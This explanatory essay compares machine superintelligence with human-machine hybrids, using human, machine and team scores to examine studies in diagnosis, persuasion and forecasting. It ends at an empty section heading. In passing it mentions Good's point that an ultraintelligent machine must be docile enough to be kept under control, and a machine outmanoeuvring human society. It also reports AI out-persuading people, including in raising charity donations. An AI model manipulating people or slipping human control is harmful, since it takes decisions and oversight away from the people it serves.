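# Superintelligent machines and human-machine hybrids: telling apart two ways of surpassing human intelligence

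## Two routes to surpassing human intelligence

Technology could surpass human intelligence in two ways. Engineers could build a machine that outperforms people by itself. If it did so by a wide margin in virtually all domains, it would be a superintelligence. Alternatively, people could use machines to extend their own thinking, an approach called intelligence amplification. A person and a machine that produce one result together are a human-machine hybrid, and such a hybrid could do what no unaided person could. Both ideas date from the first decades of electronic computing. They are easy to confuse because a person with a machine can outperform a person without one even if the person contributes nothing.

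Medical diagnosis is one example. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) tested a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that researchers had optimised for diagnostic reasoning. Clinicians read case reports and wrote a differential diagnosis for each, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. Every clinician first wrote a list unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use either search engines and standard medical resources or those same tools plus the model. They scored the lists by top-10 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis appeared among the first ten entries.

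Unaided clinicians scored 33.6%. Clinicians with search scored 44.4%, and clinicians with the model 51.7%. The model working alone scored 59.1%.

The clinicians who had the model scored higher than those without it, but 7.4 points lower than the model alone. Some of that gap may be chance, because the abstract reports significance tests for the other comparisons but not for this one. Nothing in these scores suggests that the clinicians improved on what the model would have done without them, so their lead over unaided clinicians is not evidence that the hybrid surpassed the machine.

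### Human, machine and team

H is the performance of the human alone on some task, M is the performance of the machine alone, and T is the performance of the two together, all on the same measure. In the diagnosis study, M is 59.1% and T is 51.7%. H, the score of unaided clinicians, is 33.6% in the comparison with the model and 36.1% in the comparison with the assisted groups.

Augmentation means that the human does better with the machine than without it (T > H). Synergy, which some papers call complementarity, means that the two together do better than either alone (T > max(H, M)). Synergy always includes augmentation, but augmentation very often occurs without it. In the diagnosis study, augmentation was 15.6 points (51.7 minus 36.1), while synergy was negative, at minus 7.4.

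Leaving ties aside, three quantities can fall in six orders.

| Ordering | Augmentation? | Synergy? | What has surpassed the unaided human |
|---|---|---|---|
| T > H > M | yes | yes | Only the hybrid |
| T > M > H | yes | yes | Both, and the human still adds something |
| M > T > H | yes | no | The machine; the human subtracts from it |
| M > H > T | no | no | The machine; the pairing hurts both |
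| H > T > M | no | no | Nothing |
| H > M > T | no | no | Nothing |

Tools ordinarily fit the case T > H > M. A spelling checker cannot write an essay, but a writer who has one makes fewer mistakes. If anything here has passed the human level, it is the writer and the checker together, and very little of that ability would remain without the writer.

Where T > M > H, the machine outperforms the person, but the two together outperform the machine alone. This is possible if the person and the machine make different mistakes and the team has some way of telling whose answer to trust. Both routes have then succeeded on this task, so a report that mentions only one is incomplete.

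The diagnosis study is a case of M > T > H. A clinician who copied out the model's list would have scored about as well as the model, so deferring completely gives T = M, and the person adds nothing. When T is below M, people must have overruled some of the machine's right answers or failed to draw them out. The case is easy to misreport because T is still greater than H, meaning that the person does perform better with the machine than without it.

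Anyone who knows only T and H cannot tell these three situations apart, because in all of them a person with a machine beats a person without one. When someone claims that people and AI together have surpassed people, the first thing to ask for is M, the machine's performance on its own.

An ordering also describes only one task at one date. M can rise with the next model while H stays the same, and a team with synergy one year may have none the next. No single ordering establishes superintelligence, which would require exceeding H by a large margin in virtually all domains.

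### The first texts

None of the early writers used these letters, and for most of them the distinction between augmentation and synergy mattered little in practice, because the machines of the day could do almost nothing alone on the problems that interested them. If M is close to zero, any team that beats the human also beats the machine.

The term "intelligence amplifier" goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things). He used it to mean something closer to a machine working alone than most later users of the phrase have. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) observed that few people score above 150 on IQ tests and nobody scores above 200, so society could not hope to solve its hardest problems by finding a cleverer leader. He compared this with the Romans, who could look for stronger slaves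 when they needed more force. The large gain in power came much later, when Watt tapped sources outside the body. Ashby noted that a modern workman has about a thousand horsepower at his disposal and supplies about a tenth of one himself, and that the same ratio applied to thinking would give an IQ of a million.

To show that a machine could do more than its designer, Ashby treated intelligence as selection. A child's doodling, or the jostling of molecules in the air, will eventually produce any given equation; the difficulty lies in rejecting everything else. He argued that selection can happen in two stages, with the smaller setting off the larger, which answers the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. For example, someone who picks one of two plumbers makes a one-bit choice. A secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in a directory,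 a choice of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). In the same way, a designer can specify a goal and build a mechanism that rejects one state after another until the goal holds, "acting without further reference to the designer".

Ashby's Homeostat was a small working example, made of four interacting boxes with a needle on each. If a bystander disturbed the connections, the device tried settings from a stock of about 300,000, taken from a table of random numbers, until all four needles settled at the centre. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which settings would do this. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, a dictionary entry on Ashby's idea, uses chess as an example. A program that holds only its author's list of good moves can play no better than its author, but one that computes more alternatives and remembers its successes and failures can. In both examples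 the person chooses the problem but takes no further part, and the quantity that grows is M.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, wanted people to remain part of the system. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded what he did during his working hours, and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: looking things up, plotting graphs, converting figures into comparable units. He was the only subject, and said he hoped he was not typical. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed handing that work to computers while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. Licklider expected the partnership to think as no human brain ever had, and to process data in a way that no existing machine approached. He was therefore claiming both T > H and T > M, and of the early writers he comes closest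 to claiming synergy in the modern sense.

Licklider conceded that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, but he expected a "fairly long interim" of human-machine symbiosis before that. A study group working for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider took this to leave five years for developing symbiosis and fifteen for using it, and added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He did not count every mixed system as a partnership. In some of the large control systems of his day, operators remained mainly to do the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. These people were there to help the machine, and he called such systems "semi-automatic".

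Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the fullest account of the hybrid in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined his aim as increasing people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including ones that had seemed insoluble. He pictured an architect at a three-foot screen who designs a building with a computer he calls his "clerk". The computer draws the hillside site in perspective and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

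Engelbart wanted to improve a whole system, made up of a human and the language, artifacts and methods in which that human has trained. His group at first treated the term "intelligence amplifier" as a joke and rejected it, because they had no plan to make anyone more intelligent. Engelbart later accepted the term because he concluded that the system as a whole would show more intelligence than an unaided human could, and that the amplified intelligence belonged to the system. He therefore applied Ashby's term, which had referred to a machine that solves problems for people, to a person equipped with machines. This shift may have caused much of the later confusion about "amplification", since the same phrase can now mean a rise in M or a rise in T.

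Engelbart compared performance with that of the unaided human and set no target relative to the machine alone. His word "synergism" doesn't supply a usable one. He took it from a dictionary, which defines it as a joint effect greater than the sum of the separate effects, or T > H + M. That is far stricter than the modern criterion, T > max(H, M), and makes little sense for accuracy scores. In the diagnosis study, the team would have to score above 92.7%, and if H and M were each above 50%, it would have to score above 100%, which is impossible.

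He also ran an experiment that complicates the idea of an unaided human. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and anyone who hurried had to write larger. He suggested that a civilisation with only brick-pencils would have kept different records and argued less carefully. In his view, people who work effectively in a modern culture are already heavily augmented, so H contains more technology than it seems to.

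The standard text on the machine route is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early. Under this definition, the machine must far outperform even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity without human help, so M > H everywhere by a wide margin.

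Good's argument also depends on this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities also surpasses them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He had described the same process in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he wrote that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one, and that the outcome might be Utopia or extermination. He thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

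### Vinge's claim that amplification is easier

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the two traditions side by side. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing ways of predicting the future would fail. He listed four routes:

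- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Good's route is through computers that wake up. Vinge grouped the networks and the interfaces together as intelligence amplification, in contrast to artificial intelligence, and complained that people who talk of superhuman beings usually imagine only an AI project. He thought amplification was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing, and that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He suggested that researchers deliberately pursue this approach, for instance by letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments.

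He then made the stronger claim that amplification was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on something that works should be easier than "figuring out what we really are" and then making machines that are all of that. He cited two theories from biology as precedents, which he called conjectural. One holds that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the other that mutual dependence between organisms drives evolution.

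Vinge based his estimate of the date on trends in computer hardware. Computing power had grown steadily for decades, and all of his routes except the biological one depended on it. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Seventeen years later, Vinge (2010) kept the same dates but changed the emphasis. *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk at a conference on applied AI, again lists four paths, but replaces biological improvement with a world saturated with small networked devices. He does not repeat his claim that amplification is the easier route. He observes that when networks are joined with humanity, the human side is limited to a few billion people, however good the networks are, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom".

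As of late 2026, about four years of his window remain, and the 1993 claim has held up only in part. If amplification means only T > H, it has indeed been easy. Clinicians in the diagnosis study scored well above their unaided level with ordinary search engines, and higher still with the model.

It is much more doubtful that amplification is also the shorter route to superhuman performance. Vinge assumed that people would have to understand human thinking before they could build a machine that thinks. The builders of large language models skipped that step by training networks on an enormous body of human writing, and abilities emerged that nobody had designed from a theory of the mind. That writing records problems people had already solved, so in a way the builders drew on the inheritance that Vinge had reserved for amplification. In 2023, a model built this way did better on the diagnostic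 task than both the unaided clinicians and those who used it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their lead over unaided clinicians has probably grown.

But one task that allows ten guesses is far from virtually all domains. Better machines are also better tools, and Vinge himself expected advances in AI to be used in amplification. A rise in M therefore doesn't refute him, because T may rise with it. His claim holds if T stays well ahead as M rises, but fails if M catches up on most of the tasks that matter. The diagnosis result counts against him, but settling the question would take many more tasks.

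### What "any intellect" leaves open

The definition of superintelligence that most people now cite allows for either route. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as "any intellect" that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. That intellect might be a program or, on Engelbart's view, a person with a computer or an organisation of people and computers. Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set a higher bar by requiring an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, rather than humans in general, in practically every field. It deliberately left open how such an intellect would be implemented. Two further routes would satisfy either definition: whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a brain's workings on a computer, and genetic enhancement, which would raise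 human intelligence itself.

Under so wide a definition, a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by some year can refer to a machine working alone, a human-machine hybrid, or whichever comes first, and the forecaster may not have decided which. A hybrid would count as a superintelligence in its own right only if it far outperformed humans in virtually all domains and also outperformed the machine alone. If the machine did just as well alone, it would already be the superintelligence, and the person would add nothing. Most writers use "superintelligence" only for a machine working alone, and the word has that meaning from here on unless a hybrid is named.

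## Deciding what counts as the thinker and whom to compare it with

Applying Bostrom's definition to a real system requires two choices that he left open. The first is what to count as part of the intellect. A doctor with a laptop could be one thinker, or a thinker using a tool. The second is which humans the intellect has to exceed, since human performance could be that of a first-year student or a whole teaching hospital. Both choices come before any measurement, and changing either one can change whether the system meets the definition, even if every score stays the same.

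### Where a mind ends

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave the best-known argument for counting things outside the skull as part of the thinker. They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on screen by finding and pressing a button takes about 300. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, which replaces some of the turning they would otherwise do in their imagination. Clark and Chalmers then picture a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. If turning a shape with the implant counts as thinking, it is hard to see why turning it with the button doesn't. The button's location outside the skull can't settle the question, because the dispute is about whether that location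 matters.

Under what philosophers call the parity principle, a part of the world is part of the thinking when it does a job that we would call thinking if it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend the rule from processes to beliefs with a second example. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, finds the same address, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They add a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs despite having identical brains.

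Some objections are easy to meet. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also lose her memory to drink or surgery. Reading is slower than remembering, but we would still credit beliefs to a person with a slow memory. Another objection is that real thinking has to be portable, a package that people can bring to any task. Clark and Chalmers answer that what matters is reliable access, which a calculator provides if it is always at hand. They concede that the portable package is interesting in its own right. It is roughly what people mean when they ask what an unaided human can do.

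Other objections are harder to answer. Otto's notebook may affect his thinking without being part of it, as a noisy street might. Its ink has meaning only because people read it, whereas brain states arguably have meaning of their own. Otto also decides when to open the notebook, so control seems to stay inside his head. Finally, the parity principle may be circular. An opponent could reverse the Tetris comparison, starting from the intuition that the button is only a tool and concluding that the implant is too.

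A reader can judge a claim about AI without settling this. The conditions that Clark and Chalmers think make Otto's case a clear one are more useful. Otto consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, automatically accepts what he finds there, and accepted it once before, when he wrote it down. They consider the last condition debatable. In 1998 they expected the Internet to fail several of these conditions for most people, but a chatbot on a phone probably now meets the first two for its heavier users.

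If a person automatically accepts a machine's output, it is hard to claim that the person adds something. A clinician who accepted every diagnosis from the model would fit the extended-mind picture rather well but would not improve on the model's score. So a person and a machine can form a single mind by Clark and Chalmers's standard and still show no synergy.

### Taking one part away

Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external part of such a system lowers its competence, as losing part of the brain would. A practical test is to remove the machine and the person in turn and see what the other can still do. Otto's notebook cannot find a museum without him, whereas the model in the diagnosis study did better alone than the clinicians did with its help. The test uses scores already defined, H for the human alone and M for the machine alone, and requires no theory of the mind.

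If performance collapses when either the human or the machine is removed, the ability belongs to the pair and cannot be divided into separate shares. If performance holds up without the human, the machine is the thinker on that task, whatever its makers call the arrangement.

The test is hard to apply because there is usually more than one human to remove. The model in the diagnosis study read case reports, which existed only because somebody had examined each patient, ordered tests and decided which findings to write down. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in xenobots, small living machines that researchers build from cells. They treat a xenobot as part of a network that also contains the experimenters, the AI design tools and the robots that test new designs, and conclude that the boundary of the system becomes ambiguous. Anyone who claims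 that a machine worked "alone" should therefore name the jobs that people still did, such as choosing the problem, preparing the inputs or deciding which result to keep.

H also depends on how long after the machine's removal it is measured. An engineering office that lost its computers this afternoon would produce almost nothing tomorrow, but after a year its staff might have relearned slide rules and tables, and would produce something. A clinician who has relied on a model for years and is out of practice could likewise improve with retraining. Measuring H the day after removal understates what that clinician could eventually do alone, and makes the machine look more necessary than it is.

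### Companies as a hard case

Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's cognitive system can include other people. A waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might store some of that customer's beliefs, and so might an accountant, given enough trust and reliance. An organisation consists almost entirely of arrangements like this. If a person and a notebook can together be one thinker, it is hard to say why a firm with 10,000 employees cannot be.

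One form of superintelligence that Bostrom describes in his 2014 book is collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Today's firms and scientific communities are existing cognitive systems, so by this definition a collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform them too. Bostrom thought that groups do best on problems that can be split into parts for people to solve and check separately.

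Some people go further and argue that companies are already superintelligences, and that society has had centuries of practice at living with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and others reply that companies lack most of what a superintelligence would have. An aircraft maker can design an airliner that no single engineer could, because the work can be split among many people. Choosing a chess move can't be split up like that, so a company that entered a tournament would do best to send its strongest player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat an internet team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. A company also can't copy its best employee or make her think and work a hundred times faster, and however much it earns, it recruits from the same human population as its rivals.

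The reply is convincing for companies made of people but weaker for a company that hands more and more of its work to AI systems, because software can be copied and sped up. The removal test still works here if applied in stages. The firm is a hybrid as long as its output falls when its staff leave. If the last employee could leave without changing anything, the firm would be a machine, even if it were still registered as a company.

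### Four baselines

The second choice is which human performance a machine has to exceed. In an imaginary test, engineers must find the cause of each of 100 faults in a power grid, and a machine finds the cause of 74. The human scores below are also imaginary.

| Baseline | Faults found | Does the machine surpass it? |
|---|---|---|
| A typical engineer, unaided | 52 | Yes |
| The best expert, unaided | 70 | Yes |
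| The same expert with search, manuals and ordinary software | 79 | No |
| A department of experts with those tools and a week to work | 88 | No |

A press release could truthfully say that the machine surpasses the world's best human engineer, even though it is worse than the people who now do the job for a grid operator.

Each baseline suits a different purpose. The unaided person is the natural choice for studying what brains can do, and changes little from year to year, although Engelbart's brick and pencil showed how much technology even an "unaided" person relies on. The best expert sets a demanding standard, but it rests on one person or a handful, and whoever came first in a small sample may have been lucky. An employer deciding whether to buy the machine needs to compare it with an expert using current tools, and has to date the comparison because tools improve. Institutions are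 the right baseline for claims about power, because a machine trying to outmanoeuvre human society would face governments, companies and armies, nearly all of which would use written records and other tools.

Time and money complicate all four. A department may need a week and a large budget to score 88, while the machine scores 74 in a minute. A buyer might reasonably prefer the machine without believing that it has surpassed anyone.

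The term "current tools" can also mislead, because the machine may be one of them. Suppose the expert finds 81 faults with the machine's help. That is a score for the two together, and comparing it with 74 tests whether there is synergy. This is a good question, but it isn't what most people mean when they ask whether machines have overtaken humans.

### Human ability taken with its tools

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that people with their tools are the only baseline worth using. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to the familiar picture of intelligence as a scale with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and AI rising far above both. They argue that the important property of AI is its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little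 in biology from their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because they have better knowledge and technology. In a sense, they are already superintelligent compared with people without technology. Because humans make each new tool part of their own abilities, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

This is partly true by construction, because people who have the machine can always copy its answers. No machine could surpass them unless they made its work worse by overruling it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess the human in a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But then people with AI match AI at chess only by copying its moves. The argument is reassuring only if the people contribute something themselves, and that needs evidence for each task.

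They do offer a reason to expect it. They think humans are limited mainly by speed, which is irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. In many other areas, the world is so unpredictable that some error is unavoidable, and people are already close to the best possible performance, so a better thinker would have little room to improve on them.

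From this they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two tasks. One was forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. The other was persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, counts both among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will. The results from 2026 are more mixed, and they depend on who the humans were and what they had to work with.

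### Persuasion: experts without live AI help

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with 18,978 conversations. In three of its four studies, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading language models, and the participants were not told which. The researchers compared each shift in opinion with the shift after a chat about something non-political.

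The researchers also varied the human baseline. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did. It beat the top tenth of an earlier persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had helped to choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate study, AI beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. AI was therefore more persuasive than every human group in these comparisons, though the size of its lead depended on the group.

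The humans argued without AI help. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could insert machine-written text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. The debaters may still have used chatbots in the weeks of preparation. Later, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. After this training, they again argued without AI. They gained about one point, which could be chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1. Hackenburg and colleagues compared H with M but did not measure the two working together.

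The source of AI's lead poses a difficulty for both sides. The debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while AI averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, correlated closely with how far opinions moved, and AI made about 37 of them when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. So speed was relevant. But a debater who could paste in prewritten paragraphs would have had a simple automated tool of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed their human persuaders.

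None of this tests the prediction as worded. People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, so they aren't acting against their own interest. The fourth study came closer. After talking to AI or to a professional fundraiser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the neutral chat, more than three times the fundraisers' 6.6 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted this kind of test, arguing that people often give to charity of their own accord. They were discussing a study that used £20, twenty times the amount here.

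The prediction therefore still holds, but the reasoning behind it is weaker. If trained persuaders were already near the limit of what conversation can achieve, AI should not have moved opinions further than elite debaters did, or outperformed the human persuaders as a group on all ten topics. A defender could point out that the effect faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the conversations, AI's influence on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. Lasting persuasion may well have a low limit for everyone, but AI was still ahead at the follow-up.

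### Forecasting: an unknown amount of AI help

On September 5th 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who predicted things like oil prices and restrictions on data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

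It is much less clear here that the human entrants worked without AI. The Hindustan Times reports that human forecasters already use AI for research, and quotes one who works for an AI forecasting company and consults its system as he would another professional. Some of the people who lost to the bots were therefore probably hybrids. If so, the result counts more strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor's view than a win over unaided people would have, because they expected people with AI to remain competitive. But nobody can calculate H or T from the leaderboard without knowing which entrants used which tools.

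The people who enter are also not necessarily the best forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a real case similar to the imaginary power grid. In the spring edition of the same cup, a bot that Metaculus built on a Claude model came 33rd, which put it in the top 3% when compared with all 1,130 human entrants. Only 54 of them had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and compared with those 54 the bot was in the top 61%, slightly worse than average.

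Metaculus made a stricter comparison between January and April 2026. It combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team and those of the leading bots into another, and scored both on 99 questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equality, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals won narrowly, which could be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, although Metaculus considers the team result more reliable. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but it does not report whether the professionals consulted AI. The bots had tools, and the one that won the bots' own contest ran several news and search services at once before forecasting.

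The two organisations with most at stake in the question also disagree about the baseline. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are the people with the best forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI entrants had kept improving. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its complaint is fair. A forecaster in 2024 could at best use the AI of 2024, so the benchmark compares this year's machines with an expert whose tools are two years out of date.

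A market can serve as an institutional baseline, because its price pools the judgement of everyone who trades. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had been given. By August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of these, 442 did worse than the price, which they could have copied, and none, human or machine, beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two that came close. The market isn't a purely human baseline, though, since at least one AI forecasting company bets on such markets with its own money.

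These results support rough parity with trained forecasters, which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They also fit a trend in which the bots are still improving and have only just reached the human level. The two readings predict different results in the next few tournaments. If people are close to the limit of what anyone can know about the future, the bots should level off at about the professionals' level. If the bots clearly outperform the professionals, the argument from unavoidable error fails in one of its two chosen fields. However, the questions in these contests are mostly about whether something will happen, whereas governments often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at the second kind of question.

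### "Personal" and "humanist" superintelligence

Two public uses of the word "superintelligence" show how much these choices can leave out. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He described an AI that knows its users deeply and helps them reach their own goals, perhaps through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasted this with plans to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work.

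"Personal" describes who would own and direct the system, not who would do the thinking. The glasses would meet Clark and Chalmers's first two conditions better than Otto's notebook does, so the letter could be describing a hybrid in which wearer and glasses are a single thinker. It could equally be describing an ordinary superintelligence, a machine that needs no help, with each customer getting one. The removal test would distinguish these readings, but Zuckerberg didn't say what the system could do if the user took the glasses off and left it running. He also didn't name a baseline. Someone with such an assistant might far outperform an unaided person, but if everyone has one, the relevant comparison is with other people who have the same glasses.

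Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, used the phrase "humanist superintelligence" in a November 2025 essay to describe very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits, and tends to concentrate on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. Here the thinker is easier to identify, because the machine finds the diagnosis. People keep authority over the machine, but that doesn't mean they contribute to its thinking. A hospital manager's power to switch the system off, for example, doesn't make its diagnoses more accurate.

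The difficulty with Suleyman's phrase is its breadth. A system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis but could do little else would be a superhuman specialist, far short of mastering virtually all domains. He did not specify how many fields a system must master to qualify, or whether the doctors it is compared with may look things up, consult a colleague or use an AI themselves.

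## Measuring what the human adds to the machine

To measure what specific people add to a specific machine on a given task, an experiment needs three arms, or conditions under which researchers collect results: people alone (H), the machine alone (M), and people with the machine (T). Most published experiments on generative AI have only H and T, probably because the researchers wanted to know whether the machine helps people and saw no need to test it by itself.

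### The three-arm test

The procedure is short:

1. Pick a set of items, such as case reports or photographs, and one scoring rule for all three arms.
2. Score people without the machine, leaving them whatever other tools the chosen baseline allows.
3. Score the machine without people, using the same version and the same information that the team will have.
4. Score people with the machine, after assigning participants at random to work with it or without it.
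5. Report augmentation (T − H) and synergy (T − max(H, M)) as separate numbers, each with its margin of error.

Scoring the machine alone is the easiest step to get wrong. If the experimenters give it a bare question while team members can reword the question, add context and ask again, M will be too low, and the shortfall will look like a human contribution. Part of it is, because somebody has to write a good prompt. But one good prompt can serve for thousands of items without further work from its author. A fair M is therefore the machine's score when it is set up as a competent user would set it up.

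A study without a machine-alone arm can't show synergy, because it doesn't measure M. It can only rule synergy out, which it does if the pair performs no better than the person alone, whatever M is.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that augmentation still suits cases in which legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. It is also the right measure of whether a chatbot would help a novice with dangerous biology. But most people who praise human-AI teams assume that the team beats both partners, since otherwise they could just use the better one.

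### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate the difference with two tasks that people performed: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine and identifying birds in photographs.

| Task | H | M | T | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and by 9 on the birds, so augmentation was greater on the reviews. H and T are enough to show that, but they can't show synergy, which also depends on the machine's accuracy alone and was greater on the birds. Copying the machine's verdict on every review would have scored 73%, so the people's own judgement lowered the team's accuracy by 4 points. On the birds, the team beat the machine by 17 points and the unaided people by 9.

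Both rows come from an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). In each condition, 25 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, labelled 30 items each. The "AI" was a mock-up that the researchers had set in advance to get 22 of the 30 right. It made one mistake on the 20 ordinary items and seven on the ten difficult ones. The difficult reviews were very short or full of exclamation marks, and the difficult birds were two pairs of similar species, one of wrens and one of woodpeckers.

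Some workers saw only the AI's answers. Others also got a warning on the ten difficult items, for instance that the model was only 20% accurate on items of that type. The team scores in the table appear to come from the workers who got warnings. Without the warnings, the AI's answers didn't raise overall accuracy significantly on either task. On the woodpeckers, workers who saw the answers without a warning did worse than workers who had no AI.

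The comparison with M is less fair than it looks because the warnings gave the team information that the machine didn't use. Suppose a worker had accepted every answer that came without a warning and reversed every answer that came with one, choosing the opposite verdict on the review or the other bird in the pair. This rule requires no knowledge of hotels or birds. It would have got 26 of the 30 items right, or 87%, provided that whenever the AI misidentified a difficult bird, it named the other bird in the pair. A programmer could have built the same rule into the machine. Against that improved machine, the bird team's lead shrinks from 9 points to about 3, and the hotel team's deficit grows from 4 points to about 18.

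The bird result is also statistically weak. The 95% confidence interval for the team's lead over unaided people ran from 0 to 16 points, so the true synergy may have been close to zero.

The machine was equally accurate on both tasks, yet the results were very different. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that people who start at 55% have to gain 18 points just to match the machine, while people who start at 81% are already ahead of it.

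A third task in the same experiment fits the first explanation less well. Workers who classified satellite images scored about 90% alone, far above the machine. Seeing its answers, with or without warnings, made no detectable difference to their overall accuracy. Cabrera and colleagues think there was too little room for improvement.

### Two meta-analyses

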